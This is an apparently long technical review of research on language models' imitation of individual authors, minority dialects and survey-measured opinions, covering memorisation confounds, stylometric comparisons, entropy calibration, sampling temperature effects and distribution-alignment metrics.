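*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test on 400 ordinary writers of news, email, forum posts and blogs. Each of six assistants received five samples by an author and a summary of a held-out text, and had to write that text in the author's style. As a baseline, four of the assistants also wrote from the summary alone. For Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, the table shows how often an attribution system ranked the right author in its top five out of 50 to 150 candidates.

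| Genre | Real text | Generated from summary only | Generated with five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 95% | 86% | 93% |
| Email | 80% | 27% | 62% |
| Forum posts | 90% | 19% | 31% |
| Blogs | 96% | 19% | 39% |

News scores are high largely because journalists tend to stick to their own subjects, so text generated from the summary alone is enough to identify most of them. Adding writing samples improves on this baseline by only 7 points for news, against 35 for email. Shared subject matter also inflates the verification results, because the verifier compared each generated text with the original that the summary came from. About 85% of emails passed even when the model had seen none of the author's writing.

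The measures can also lead to opposite conclusions about whether an imitation succeeded. In a follow-up with three of the models, the verifier accepted only 19% of the generated blog posts. Yet when Wang and colleagues compared posts with profiles built from stylometric features, the generated posts were closer to the right author than to others 83% of the time, compared with 82% for real posts. Punctuation and word categories may be easier to match than the features the verifier uses, or the verifier may be rejecting posts partly because they show signs of machine writing.

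Size made little difference in the one closed model family with two sizes. The samples raised GPT-4o's attribution score by 31 points for email, 8 for forum posts and 22 for blogs. For the smaller GPT-4o mini, the gains were 29, 7 and 22. Giving the models ten samples instead of two also barely helped. These results may not hold for base models, because all six models were post-trained and wrote at a temperature of 0. At that setting, a model always picks the most probable token, so it tends to drop habits that an author shows only some of the time.

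### When recall passes for imitation

A model can also do well on every measure by copying from its training text. Suppose a larger model predicts an author's new writing no better than a smaller one, at 0.80 bits per byte, but has memorised a tenth of the test text and predicts that part with almost no loss. Its average falls to 0.72. This drop of 0.08 is four times the improvement in author-specific gain in the earlier example, and none of it reflects style. Comparing predictions made after the author's samples with those made after someone else's removes part of the problem, because a memorised passage is easy to predict in both cases. But samples from the same book may help the model recall the passage, which would look the same as learning from style.

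This biases comparisons between models of different sizes, because larger models memorise more. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, gave 20 base models from six families 32 tokens of their own training text and checked whether each model's most likely continuation matched the next 32. Within families, the share of matches rose steadily with size. Larger models also memorised rarer text, and in most families they memorised more ordinary prose relative to code and other highly structured text. In OpenLLaMA, prose rose from 22% of memorised passages at 3 billion parameters to 28% at 13 billion. Large models may therefore have memorised passages by obscure authors too. But rates differed up to a hundredfold between families, so a model's size alone is a poor guide to how much it has memorised.

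Larger models also need to see a sentence fewer times to memorise it. This doesn't seem to depend on their better grasp of language, since *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports the same effect for random sequences of zeros and ones.

The nearest thing to a comparison of famous and obscure authors is a study of memorised books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, examined 200 books and 14 models that continue text. They moved a window along each book and calculated the probability that the model would produce the next 50 tokens exactly, given the previous 50. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, so it is normally minute. Even if the model gives every token a probability of 90%, the whole passage has a probability of only about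 0.5%. The table shows how much of two novels lay in passages that a model would reproduce at least half the time:

| Model (billions of parameters) | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia (12) | 0.08% | 0.26% |
| Llama 1 (65) | 4.4% | 0.10% |
| Llama 3.1 (70) | 43% | 0.12% |

*Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, is a much less famous book, and all three models had it in their training data. If a tester used these two novels to measure imitation, the newer and larger models would seem to have become much better at imitating only the famous author, because they recall more of the famous book. The number of parameters doesn't fully explain this difference, since the two Llama models are almost the same size and differ mainly in how Meta trained them.

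The most reliable control is text that the model cannot have seen. Cooper and colleagues ran their procedure on four books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training, and the only passages it flagged were copyright notices and popular quotations. New work by a famous author is a fair test of style because the model can use what it learned from the author's earlier books but can't recite the new text. The text has to be newer than the latest training cut-off among the models compared, or the models with later cut-offs get an advantage.

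Recent text has its own drawback because its author may have had help from a chatbot. Unpublished letters or drafts from before chatbots avoid this problem, but later models may train on them once someone posts the test set online. If a model's training data is public, a tester can instead search it for each test passage. This catches exact copies but may miss lightly edited ones.

### Grammar and rhetoric at two sizes

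*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence on the effect of model size because it includes base models. The researchers took 12,000 human texts, from academic papers to film scripts, and extracted two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each. They gave each model the first chunk, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the result with the second chunk. The models were Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, plus GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. After removing refusals and unusable answers, the researchers had 8,290 texts with continuations from all six models.

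They counted 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber developed to distinguish kinds of writing, such as passives, hedges and nominalisations (nouns like "development" made from other words). The instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses, as in "leaning on his agility", at two to five times the human rate. The base models were much closer to human rates. But the larger models generally deviated from human writing in the same ways as the smaller ones, and a classifier trained to identify the source of each text often confused the two sizes of the same model.

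However, a classifier that added up the evidence from each feature could still tell base-model text from human text about 75% of the time, compared with well over 90% for the tuned models. A classifier that could also use combinations of features did better on the base models, so they apparently get individual rates roughly right but combine features in ways that people don't. Base models also repeat themselves. Llama 3 8B used the name "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, mostly because it wrote the name 308 times in a single document. Counting the documents that contain a word, as well as its total uses, helps guard against this kind of repetition skewing the comparison.

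Averages over thousands of texts can't show whether a model imitates individuals, because a model that gave every author the average number of semicolons would match the overall average perfectly. A better test, which the paired design allows, is whether each continuation is closer to its own author's second chunk than to the second chunks of other authors in the same genre. Running this test on the two base models would show whether the larger one better reproduces the differences between authors.

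Any such comparison has to allow for how much authors vary from one page to the next. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, divide the difference between model and human text by the normal variation between two consecutive chunks of human text. If an author's own chunks typically differ by four nominalisations per thousand words, a model that is off by three has not clearly failed.

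### Training objective against scale

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that training objectives affect style more than scale does. Mahapatra counted 24 features, including semicolons, bullet points and phrases such as "delve into", in 1,000 outputs from each of 13 existing models. Each model's rate for each feature was divided by the rate in a sample of human text, and the model's score was the average of its 24 ratios. A score of 100% means that the model used the features at the human rate on average. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between size and score was 0.21, which was not significant.

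That correlation mixes base models, instruction-tuned models and commercial systems of undisclosed size. The five base models on their own look rather different:

| Base model | Parameters (billions) | Average ratio | Highest ratio for one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.41 | 113% | 625% |
| OLMo 2 | 1 | 808% | 9,898% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 397% | 4,391% |
| Mistral | 7 | 294% | 2,389% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 1,239% | 17,759% |

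Here the rank correlation is 0.6, with larger models tending to deviate more. With only five models, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 35% of the time, so this isn't evidence that size makes style worse or that size is irrelevant. The models also come from different developers and were trained on different text.

A single rare phrase can dominate the average. "Delve into" contributes about 740 of Llama 3.1's 1,239 points, but by the study's figures it occurs only about 18 times in the 30 million tokens of human text behind the baseline. Averaging also lets overuse of one feature cancel underuse of another. Fifteen of Pythia's 24 features were off by more than 10%, even though its average of 113% looks almost perfect.

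The prompts are a further problem because all 15 asked for expository essays on subjects like remote work and climate change, while the human baseline was a broad mixture of documents. "In conclusion" would also be far more common in human answers to the same prompts than on the average web page. Mahapatra attributes a large part of the deviation to this change of context. Judging imitation would require human essays on the same topics.

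The evidence that the objective matters comes from four versions of Pythia with 410 million parameters, trained from scratch. Three had an extra term in the objective that rewarded spreading probability over more tokens. The average ratio was 63% without the term, 96% with a weak version and 78% with the strongest, so the objective can change these scores. Mahapatra prefers the strongest version, partly because its output was more varied, but its perplexity on real text was 787, compared with 48 for the ordinary model. That is 4 extra bits of loss per token, which makes it a far worse imitator of human writing by the measure that base models are trained on.

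The study therefore varied the objective at one size but never varied size with the objective fixed, so it doesn't show which matters more. Its evidence that instruction tuning doesn't worsen style is also weak. The score rose with tuning in three of the four pairs of base and tuned models, nearly 13-fold in OLMo 2, and the lack of statistical significance is mostly due to how much the 24 ratios vary. Reinhart and colleagues, using thousands of matched texts, found a clear effect of tuning and little effect of size.

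### Why a persona is not an author

One finding does favour larger models. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven instruction-tuned models play fictional characters, such as HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from *The Office*, through conversations of more than 100 rounds. Another model judged whether the replies fitted the character. All seven drifted back towards their ordinary assistant manner, especially when the user asked for help with recipes or travel plans.

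Larger models drifted less. When the researchers sorted the models into three size classes, each step up in class reduced the decline on character-specific questions by about 18 points (95% confidence interval 13 to 23). Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only model in the top class, so part of this effect may come from differences between developers. But in the three model families that had two sizes, the larger model also tended to decline less. Even the largest models declined significantly.

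Keeping up a persona is a different skill from imitating an author. The models worked from a short description of a well-known character, and a judge can recognise HAL 9000 from a few stock traits. The word "Magnificent" was one of the patterns that set Gemini's replies apart when it played Gaston, the boastful villain of *Beauty and the Beast*. A caricature would score well on such a test. A real author has no official description, and held-out text shows how often they use each word. The drift may also be specific to assistants, since a base model has no trained assistant manner to fall back on. It could still slide into generic prose as its own output fills the context.

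### The missing test of famous and obscure authors

No published study appears to have compared base models of several sizes on famous and obscure authors. The Pythia models would suit such an experiment because they range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same public corpus, the Pile. Writing from 2021 and most of 2022 could serve as test text, since the Pile dates from 2020 and ChatGPT had not yet been released. The OLMo 2 base models could extend the test to 32 billion parameters, but they would need newer test text because they were trained later.

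The tester would recruit perhaps 100 widely published authors and 100 little-known ones, matched for genre, country and age. The tester would measure fame by searching the training corpus for each author's work, because book sales don't show how much of it the model was trained on. Each model would then predict the same held-out passages with four kinds of context: none, the author's name alone, samples by a matched author, and samples by the author. Predictions made with the name alone would show what the model retained about the author from training, and those made with the author's samples would show what it can learn from the context.

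If larger models imitate better mainly because they have stored more about known writers, the gain from naming the author should grow with model size for famous authors and stay near zero for obscure ones. If they are better at learning from the prompt, the gain from including samples of the author's writing should grow for both groups, and obscure authors might even catch up. Losses could also fall everywhere while neither gain changes, which would mean that larger models predict writing better in general without getting better at imitating particular authors.

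The models should also write their own continuations at temperature 1. After a check for copied sentences, a verifier would compare these with the author's held-out text and with text by matched authors. Running the verifier on real passages by the same author would show what pass rate to expect from a perfect imitator.

Two hundred authors should be enough for the prediction test. If the author-specific gain varied between authors with a standard deviation of 0.05 bits per byte, the difference between the two groups' averages would have a standard error of about 0.007, so the test could detect a difference of 0.02. Context length is a tighter limit. Pythia can process at most 2,048 tokens at once, or about 1,500 words for the samples and test passage combined, and some authors' habits may not show in that much text.

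## Checking whether a model's range of text matches the human range

A model could imitate a dialect or an author convincingly in every sample and still sound like the same few people. To imitate a population, it must also produce each kind of text about as often as people do. Researchers test this by checking calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match actual frequencies. But most work on calibration concerns whether answers are correct, and a model can be well calibrated on answers while its writing is too uniform or too erratic.

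### Calibration of answers

A model's answers are calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time on the questions it answers with 70% confidence. In a multiple-choice test, its confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen token, A, B, C or D. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large base models were well calibrated on such questions, and that calibration improved with size. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the base version of GPT-4 was also well calibrated, and that post-training made it less so. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports much the same for current base and post-trained models.

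In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested calibration on free-form answers. They sampled many answers to each question, had another model merge those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and took the share of the most common answer as the confidence. Base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and size made little difference. The researchers attribute the good calibration to training. A model that was 70% confident but only 60% accurate could lower its log loss just by giving its most common answers less probability, and training should already have made such an easy improvement.

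Papers disagree about the effect of model size. *BaseCal* (2026) describes a method that uses a base model to correct the confidence of its post-trained version. The method worked better with larger models, which the paper attributes to the better calibration of larger base models. But calibration can improve without models getting better at estimating their uncertainty. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) examined the confidence that models state in words. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% at every size, so calibration improved only because larger models were right more often.

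Good calibration on answers doesn't show that a model imitates minority writers faithfully. These questions have correct answers, whereas dialect features and opinions are used or held by some share of people. The tests also check only the probability of the model's most probable answer, so the rest of the distribution could be wrong. Merging answers by meaning discards the differences in wording that make up a dialect. A model can also be calibrated on average without distinguishing between writers, as when it gives habitual "be" the same probability for everyone.

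A tester could adapt the method to sort continuations into AAE and SAE, because the theory behind it allows any rule for sorting outputs. After openings that the model continues in AAE 30% of the time, about 30% of the real continuations should be in AAE. The theory gives less reason to expect this match for a rare dialect, since correcting an error on it would barely lower the overall loss.

### Entropy calibration

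Calibration of text needs a measure of how varied a model's writing is. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model q entropy calibrated if

H(q) = L(p, q)

H(q) is the model's entropy, the average of −log q over text that the model writes. L(p, q) is its log loss, the average of −log q over text that people write. The two should be equal. If the entropy is too high, the model's writing tends to be incoherent, and if it is too low, the writing tends to be repetitive.

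A perfect imitator would pass this test, but so would some very poor ones. A program that picks each word at random, according to how common it is in English, is entropy calibrated because its output contains the same words as human text in the same proportions. The test can therefore show that a model's range is wrong, but not that it is right.

Braverman, Chen and colleagues introduced this check in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) and found that models failed it. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on real text and 61.2 on its own long generations, a difference of about 1.4 bits per step. The excess builds up as the model continues its own text, because one odd word makes the next prediction less certain, which makes another odd word more likely. Braverman and colleagues also proved that even a very low loss per step guarantees little about long texts.

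### Why scale helps so little with prose

Cao and colleagues asked whether this problem would disappear in larger models. They began with a toy model that memorises how often each token occurs in m training tokens and generates tokens at those frequencies. If it generates a token that appeared only once in training, it "derails" and produces high-entropy text from then on.

How often this happens depends on how common rare tokens are. Suppose the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. The model sees a token about once if its probability is around 1/m, and such tokens have ranks around m^(1/α). The number of tokens seen exactly once therefore grows as m^(1/α). The model generates each of them with probability 1/m, so the chance of derailing at any step is proportional to

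m^(1/α) / m = m^(1/α − 1)

If α is close to 1, as it is for prose, the exponent is close to zero. More training text gives the model more examples of the rare tokens it has already seen, but it adds new rare tokens almost as fast. Code has fewer rare tokens and a larger α, so the chance of derailing falls sooner.

They then tested four families of base models, from 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters. Each model read 128 tokens of human text and continued it for up to 1,024 more. The calibration error is the average entropy per step minus the average log loss on the real continuation. The table shows how this error changed with model size, as the exponent of a power law:

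| Text | α | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories from Reddit | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Programming solutions | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

An exponent of −0.10 means that the error is proportional to m^−0.10. Dividing the error by 10 then takes 10^10 times as much data, because (10^10)^0.10 = 10, and halving it takes 2^10, or about 1,000, times as much. With an exponent of −0.33, dividing the error by 10 takes about 1,000 times as much data, and halving it takes about eight times as much.

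The measurements fit the theory less closely than the table suggests. The theory concerns the amount of training data, but the measurements compare models by number of parameters. All the Pythia models trained for one pass over the same text, so the toy model gives no reason for the larger ones to do better, yet they did better on code. The prediction for Wikipedia also falls outside the formula's range, because the derivation assumes an unlimited vocabulary, which requires α above 1. Three kinds of text are too few to establish a relationship, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge.

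The newer families did improve on prose. Their error scales with an exponent of −0.13, so growing from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters cuts it nearly in half. Cao and colleagues suspect that changes in training data helped these models, especially a late stage of training on higher-quality and less diverse text. If so, some of the improvement may have come from narrowing the range of voices, which would be bad for minority writers.

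### Where the missing probability goes

An earlier paper, *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022), measured errors on individual sentences. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million web sentences and treated its output as an artificial language whose probabilities they could calculate exactly. They then trained new models on a million sentences of that language and tested them on 500,000 others.

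The new models gave the test sentences too little probability. Any imperfect model does this on average, because the average shortfall in log-probability is the KL divergence, which is zero only for a perfect model. The shortfall was also larger for rarer sentences, which is more informative. Length may explain part of this, since long sentences are rarer and errors add up over their tokens. GPT-2 medium did slightly better than GPT-2 small, but the difference was mostly within the margin of error. Training on more sentences, up to 30 million, reduced the shortfall at first and then stopped helping.

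LeBrun and colleagues also looked at where the missing probability had gone. They garbled the test sentences by repeatedly swapping, deleting, inserting and replacing tokens at random, and found that the model gave the garbled versions too much probability. The missing probability had not gone to common sentences, which counts against the idea that models neglect rare text because they favour the most common text. This is only indirect evidence about minority writers, because almost any sentence of more than a few words is rare, including those by majority writers, and the models were tiny by current standards.

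### Professional fiction

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion from Cao and colleagues. Sui used short stories from *The New Yorker* and from workshops for skilled writers. Each of 28 base and post-trained models was given a story up to some point and generated the next sentence, which was cut to the length of the real one. Sui then compared the model's log loss on the human sentence with its log loss on its own sentence.

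Human sentences were two to four times as surprising to the models as the models' own. For the base model OLMo 2 7B, the figures were roughly 3.5 and 1.6 bits per token on *New Yorker* stories. The table gives the median ratio for the three families with more than one size:

| Family (billions of parameters) | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (7, 13, 32) | 2.18, 2.19, 2.15 | 3.01, 2.48, 2.32 |
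| OLMo 3 (7, 32) | 2.20, 2.15 | 3.30, 2.99 |
| Gemma 3 (4, 12, 27) | 2.21, 2.15, 2.33 | 3.90, 3.29, 3.60 |

The gap for base models hardly changes with size. Instruction tuning usually widened it, but less so in the larger models.

Sui puts more weight on measuring how much the preceding story helps a model predict the next sentence. The story helped base models predict their own sentences more than human ones, by about 2 to 3.6 bits per token. Models may be relying too heavily on what the story has already established. This gap was 6% to 14% smaller for the largest base model in each family than for the smallest, so larger base models were slightly closer to the human writers on this measure.

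### Why the two studies disagree

Cao and colleagues found that text written by base models is more surprising to those models than human text is, while Sui found that it is about half as surprising as human text. Both sampled at a temperature of 1 from the full distribution, so sampling settings don't explain the conflict. The choice of human text doesn't explain it either, at least for post-trained models. When Sui tested eight of those on stories from the Reddit forum that Cao and colleagues used, human text was still about three times as surprising as the models' own text.

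Length explains part of the difference between the two results. Sui's sentences average about 22 tokens and always follow human text, so errors have little room to accumulate. Sui also reports medians, which a few incoherent samples barely affect, while Cao and colleagues report means. These differences could explain why Sui found no excess entropy, but they don't explain a large deficit, because a well-calibrated model that has barely started to drift should assign about the same surprisal to human and generated text.

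Imputed probabilities are unlikely to have caused the gap. Sui's software gave exact probabilities only for the 20 most probable tokens at each position, and Sui assigned any other human token a probability somewhat below that of the 20th. Sui argues that this makes human text look less surprising than it is, in which case the real gap is even larger. If that argument is wrong, the error is still probably too small to explain the gap. If one human token in ten fell outside the top 20, the imputed values would have to overstate the surprise of each such token by 17 to 20 bits to create the whole gap of 1.7 to 2 bits in base models.

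Whether a model scores its own text matters more. The ratio of human to model surprise was between 3.2 and 3.9 when four instruction-tuned models scored their own sentences, and between 1.02 and 1.16 when Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored them instead. Sui attributes the drop to models' familiarity with their own output. But Cao and colleagues also had models score their own text, as entropy calibration requires, and found the opposite. Sui didn't repeat the check with base models.

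The software may instead have recorded the wrong probabilities. In a separate test, Sui raised the temperature from 1 to 1.5, which makes a model choose unlikely tokens far more often. At the higher temperature, OLMo 2 7B Instruct's sentences were about 5 bits per token more surprising when the model scored them without the story, but only about 0.2 bits more surprising when it scored them with the story. It is hard to see how a story could make such erratic text predictable. The software recorded the with-story probabilities while the model was writing, and the without-story probabilities in a second pass over the finished text. If it logged the probability of the most likely token at each step of writing, instead of the token the model drew, that error would produce this pattern and make all model text look too predictable.

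This is a conjecture. Rescoring the base models' sentences in a second pass, with the story included, would test it. In the check with Llama, human and model text were scored in the same way, and the gap nearly vanished. Until someone does the same for base models, the measurements by Cao and colleagues are better evidence about those models' range, and Sui's flat ratios are weak evidence about the effect of size.

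### What sampling settings do to a minority

Most software avoids incoherent text by making unlikely tokens even less likely. A temperature T below 1 does this by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Suppose a model correctly gives the majority's word a probability of 90% and the minority's word 10%. At a temperature of 0.7, the minority's share becomes

0.1^(1/0.7) / (0.9^(1/0.7) + 0.1^(1/0.7)) ≈ 4%

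| Setting | Minority's share |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 10% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 8% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 4% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 1% |
| Top-p of 0.9 | 0% |

Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, stopping once their total probability reaches p. Here the majority's word alone reaches the 90% threshold, so the sampler never produces the minority's word.

The loss is smaller when the difference between the groups is spread over several tokens. If the minority's phrase takes two token choices with a probability of about 32% each, its share is still 10%, but a temperature of 0.5 reduces that to 3%, compared with 1% when a single token separates the groups. A tester therefore can't predict the loss from a group's share alone, and should sample at a temperature of 1 with no truncation.

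Cao and colleagues tried temperatures between 0.8 and 0.95 and found that lower temperatures reduced entropy but raised the log loss on human text. In the 90/10 example, a temperature of 0.7 lowers the loss on the majority's word by 0.09 bits and raises it on the minority's word by 1.3 bits. The temperature that brought the calibration error to zero was similar for small and large models. Getting coherent prose from a larger base model therefore requires sharpening its output about as much as a small model's, which worsens the fit to minority writers by a similar amount.

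This trade-off may be avoidable. Cao and colleagues proved that a procedure could calibrate entropy without raising average log loss by lowering the probability of tokens that tend to lead to high-entropy text, but their version is too slow to use. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) presents a practical method based on the same idea. It produced more diverse text than standard sampling, and language models acting as judges preferred it.

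Methods that steer a model away from uncertain continuations could still suppress a dialect. Yang found that post-trained models are usually less certain of the next token in African American English than in Standard American English. If base models are similar, these methods may steer away from African American English as well as from nonsense. The guarantee about average log loss gives a small group little protection, because the group's text contributes little to the average.

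### Telling minority voices from noise

High entropy means that a model spreads its probability widely, but this doesn't necessarily benefit minority writers, because the extra variety can be nonsense. Cao and colleagues printed excerpts from Qwen2.5 14B's continuations of Wikipedia articles. Those with about 3.7 bits of entropy per token read like normal prose, while those with 7 to 11 bits were incoherent, and the worst was a jumble of web code and stray characters.

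A small amount of gibberish can hide a lack of variety in a model's readable text. Suppose a model's log loss on human text is 3.5 bits per token. In 96% of its samples, the entropy is 3.3 bits per token because the model underrepresents unusual voices, and the other 4% are gibberish at 11 bits. The average entropy is then about 3.6 bits, so by this measure the model looks slightly too varied. Excluding the gibberish lowers the average to 3.3 bits and reveals that the readable text is too uniform.

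Noise can also be mistaken for dialect. LeBrun and colleagues garbled some sentences by deleting tokens, and AAE speakers can leave out "is". A model that gives too much probability to sentences with any word missing will give some to "She at work now" without having learned anything about AAE. But AAE speakers can drop "is" from "She is at work" and not from the end of "I know where she is", so a model that has learned the rule should give much more probability to the first omission than to the second.

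A tester could measure entropy calibration separately for each group of speakers to find out whether scale widens a base model's range to include minorities. Base models of several sizes would continue openings by known speakers of African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE). For each group, the tester would compare the entropy of the model's text with its log loss on the human text at 20, 100 and 500 tokens. Native speakers would then mark which samples are coherent and which are in AAE. If larger models improve only by writing less nonsense, the share of samples that are coherent will rise, but the share of coherent samples that are in AAE will stay the same.

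## Getting a distribution of opinions out of a model

A group's range of opinions is easier to check than the range of its prose, because surveys record how many people give each answer. Finding out what the model would answer is the hard part, because different ways of asking it can give very different results.

### From survey to test

The tester chooses a survey question and a group, such as Protestants. The human distribution is the share of the group that chose each option, weighted to correct for kinds of people the survey reached too rarely. The tester then asks the model the same question, usually with a description of the group, and works out how its answers divide among the options. The score is the distance between the two distributions, averaged over many questions.

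Say a survey asks how much people worry about crime. The table compares a group's answers with those of three invented models and with a uniform distribution, which splits the answers evenly:

| Source of answers | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all | Total variation distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | – | – |
| Model A | 30% | 50% | 15% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
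| Model B | 30% | 30% | 15% | 25% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Model C | 55% | 30% | 15% | 0% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Uniform | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.30 | 0.75 |

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, which equals the share of answers that would have to change for them to match. For model A it is (0.20 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.20. Wasserstein distance also counts how many steps along the scale those answers have to move. It is 0.20 for model A, where 20% of answers have to move one step, and 0.60 for model B, where 20% have to move three.

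Wasserstein distance suits ordered answers like these, though it treats the steps between answers as equal. For unordered options, such as religions, total variation distance makes more sense.

Both distances rank model C first, although it never gives the minority opinion. If 5% of people hold an opinion, leaving it out adds only 0.05 to the total variation distance. KL divergence, the extra log loss from using the model to predict the group's answers, would be infinite for model C. But it is unreliable when the tester estimates the model's distribution from a few dozen answers, because a rare opinion can be missing by chance. A tester who cares about minority opinions should report how often the model gives the group's rarest answers, as well as the average distance.

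Small groups also get worse scores because their figures contain more sampling error. If a group's figures in the table came from only 30 respondents, the minimum that Ziems and colleagues accept, even a perfect model would be about 0.11 away from them in total variation distance. With 1,000 respondents, the distance would be about 0.02.

### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Most later tests follow the method Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues used in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). Their dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, with the answers of 60 US demographic groups. They tested nine base and post-trained models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, with between 350 million and 178 billion parameters. They gave each model a question with lettered options, took its probabilities for "A", "B" and so on as the next token, and rescaled them to add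 up to 100%.

They converted Wasserstein distance into an alignment score between 0 and 1 by dividing it by its maximum (3 for a four-option question) and subtracting the result from 1. All 60 groups were closer to the US public than any model was. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. The base models were closest to moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people on low incomes. All the models poorly matched the opinions of widowed people and people over 65.

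Describing a group in the prompt usually brought a model's answers closer to that group's, but only modestly, and the model still matched some groups better than others. Even this gain may be overstated, because the researchers tried three ways of describing the group and, for each question, kept whichever brought the model closest to the group's real answers. Picking the best of three this way would produce some gain even if the descriptions were useless.

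In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. They tested one post-trained model from Anthropic. With no country in the prompt, its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking how someone from a particular country would respond moved the answers towards those of people in that country. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not have this effect.

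Even when the match improves on average, a model can overcorrect on a single question. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, and 42% said it is acceptable. By default, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When asked how a Russian would answer, it gave "unacceptable" 73.9% and "acceptable" only 0.5%. Its probability for "unacceptable" went from 30 points too low to 43 points too high.

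*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. It found that newer models match public opinion fairly well on broad social issues but poorly on religion, especially the views of religious minorities.

### Letters, free text and stated percentages

The table sets out three ways of getting a model's distribution:

| Method | What it measures | What it suits |
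|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | How likely each option's letter is to come next | Cheap tests of base models on many questions |
| Free-text answers that a judge sorts into options | What the model writes when it answers as a member of the group | Testing imitation |
| Stated distribution | What percentages the model gives when asked about the group | Predicting survey results with a post-trained model |

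Grief-Albert and colleagues call the second method emulation, because the distribution comes from counting many individual answers, and the third estimation.

Reading first-token probabilities takes one model run per prompt and has no sampling error. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that researchers adopted this method for base models because they follow instructions badly, and their free completions can be impossible to interpret. But the probabilities are informative only if the model was going to write an answer letter. Grief-Albert and colleagues ended their base-model prompt with "My choice is Letter:" to make this more likely. Testers should publish the total probability of all the letters before rescaling. If that total is only 2%, the rescaled figures describe answers the model would rarely write.

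With post-trained models, the most probable answer letter often differs from the answer the model writes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the two on 414 OpinionQA questions in *My Answer is C*. For the chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, they differed up to 66% of the time, often because the model refused to answer. The figure fell to 13% for the version with 70 billion. A first-token test could therefore make larger chat models look more faithful just because they follow the answer format more often. Even for the 70-billion-parameter model, "C" was the most probable letter about 85% of the time when the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C".

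A model can also answer in free text instead of choosing a lettered option. Grief-Albert and colleagues wrote the start of an interview in which the participant identifies as, for example, a Democrat and then hears a survey question without its options. The base model then wrote the participant's reply. They collected 100 replies to each of 59 Pew questions on economic issues, and another language model matched each reply to one of the four options or marked it unusable. On average, 79% to 87% of replies were usable, depending on the base model.

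The main weakness of this method is the judge, which agreed with a human annotator on 74% of 200 replies. Many such errors cancel out in the totals, but they can still badly distort the estimate for a rare opinion. If 5% of people hold a view and the judge wrongly assigns another 5% of replies to it, the view will look twice as common as it is. The limited number of replies also adds error. With 80 usable replies, even a perfect imitator of the group in the first table would have an average total variation distance of about 0.07.

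A stated distribution is simpler to get. The tester asks the model what percentage of the group chose each option. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared this with two other methods on five post-trained models. The questions came from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey about which books people would read. Besides first-token probabilities, they had the models write a sequence of 30 letters, as if 30 members of the group had answered in turn. These are the average total variation distances for two of the models:

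| Method | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Stated distribution | 0.229 | 0.244 |
| Sequence of 30 letters | 0.278 | 0.328 |
| First-token probabilities | 0.550 | 0.495 |
| Uniform distribution, for comparison | 0.363 | 0.363 |

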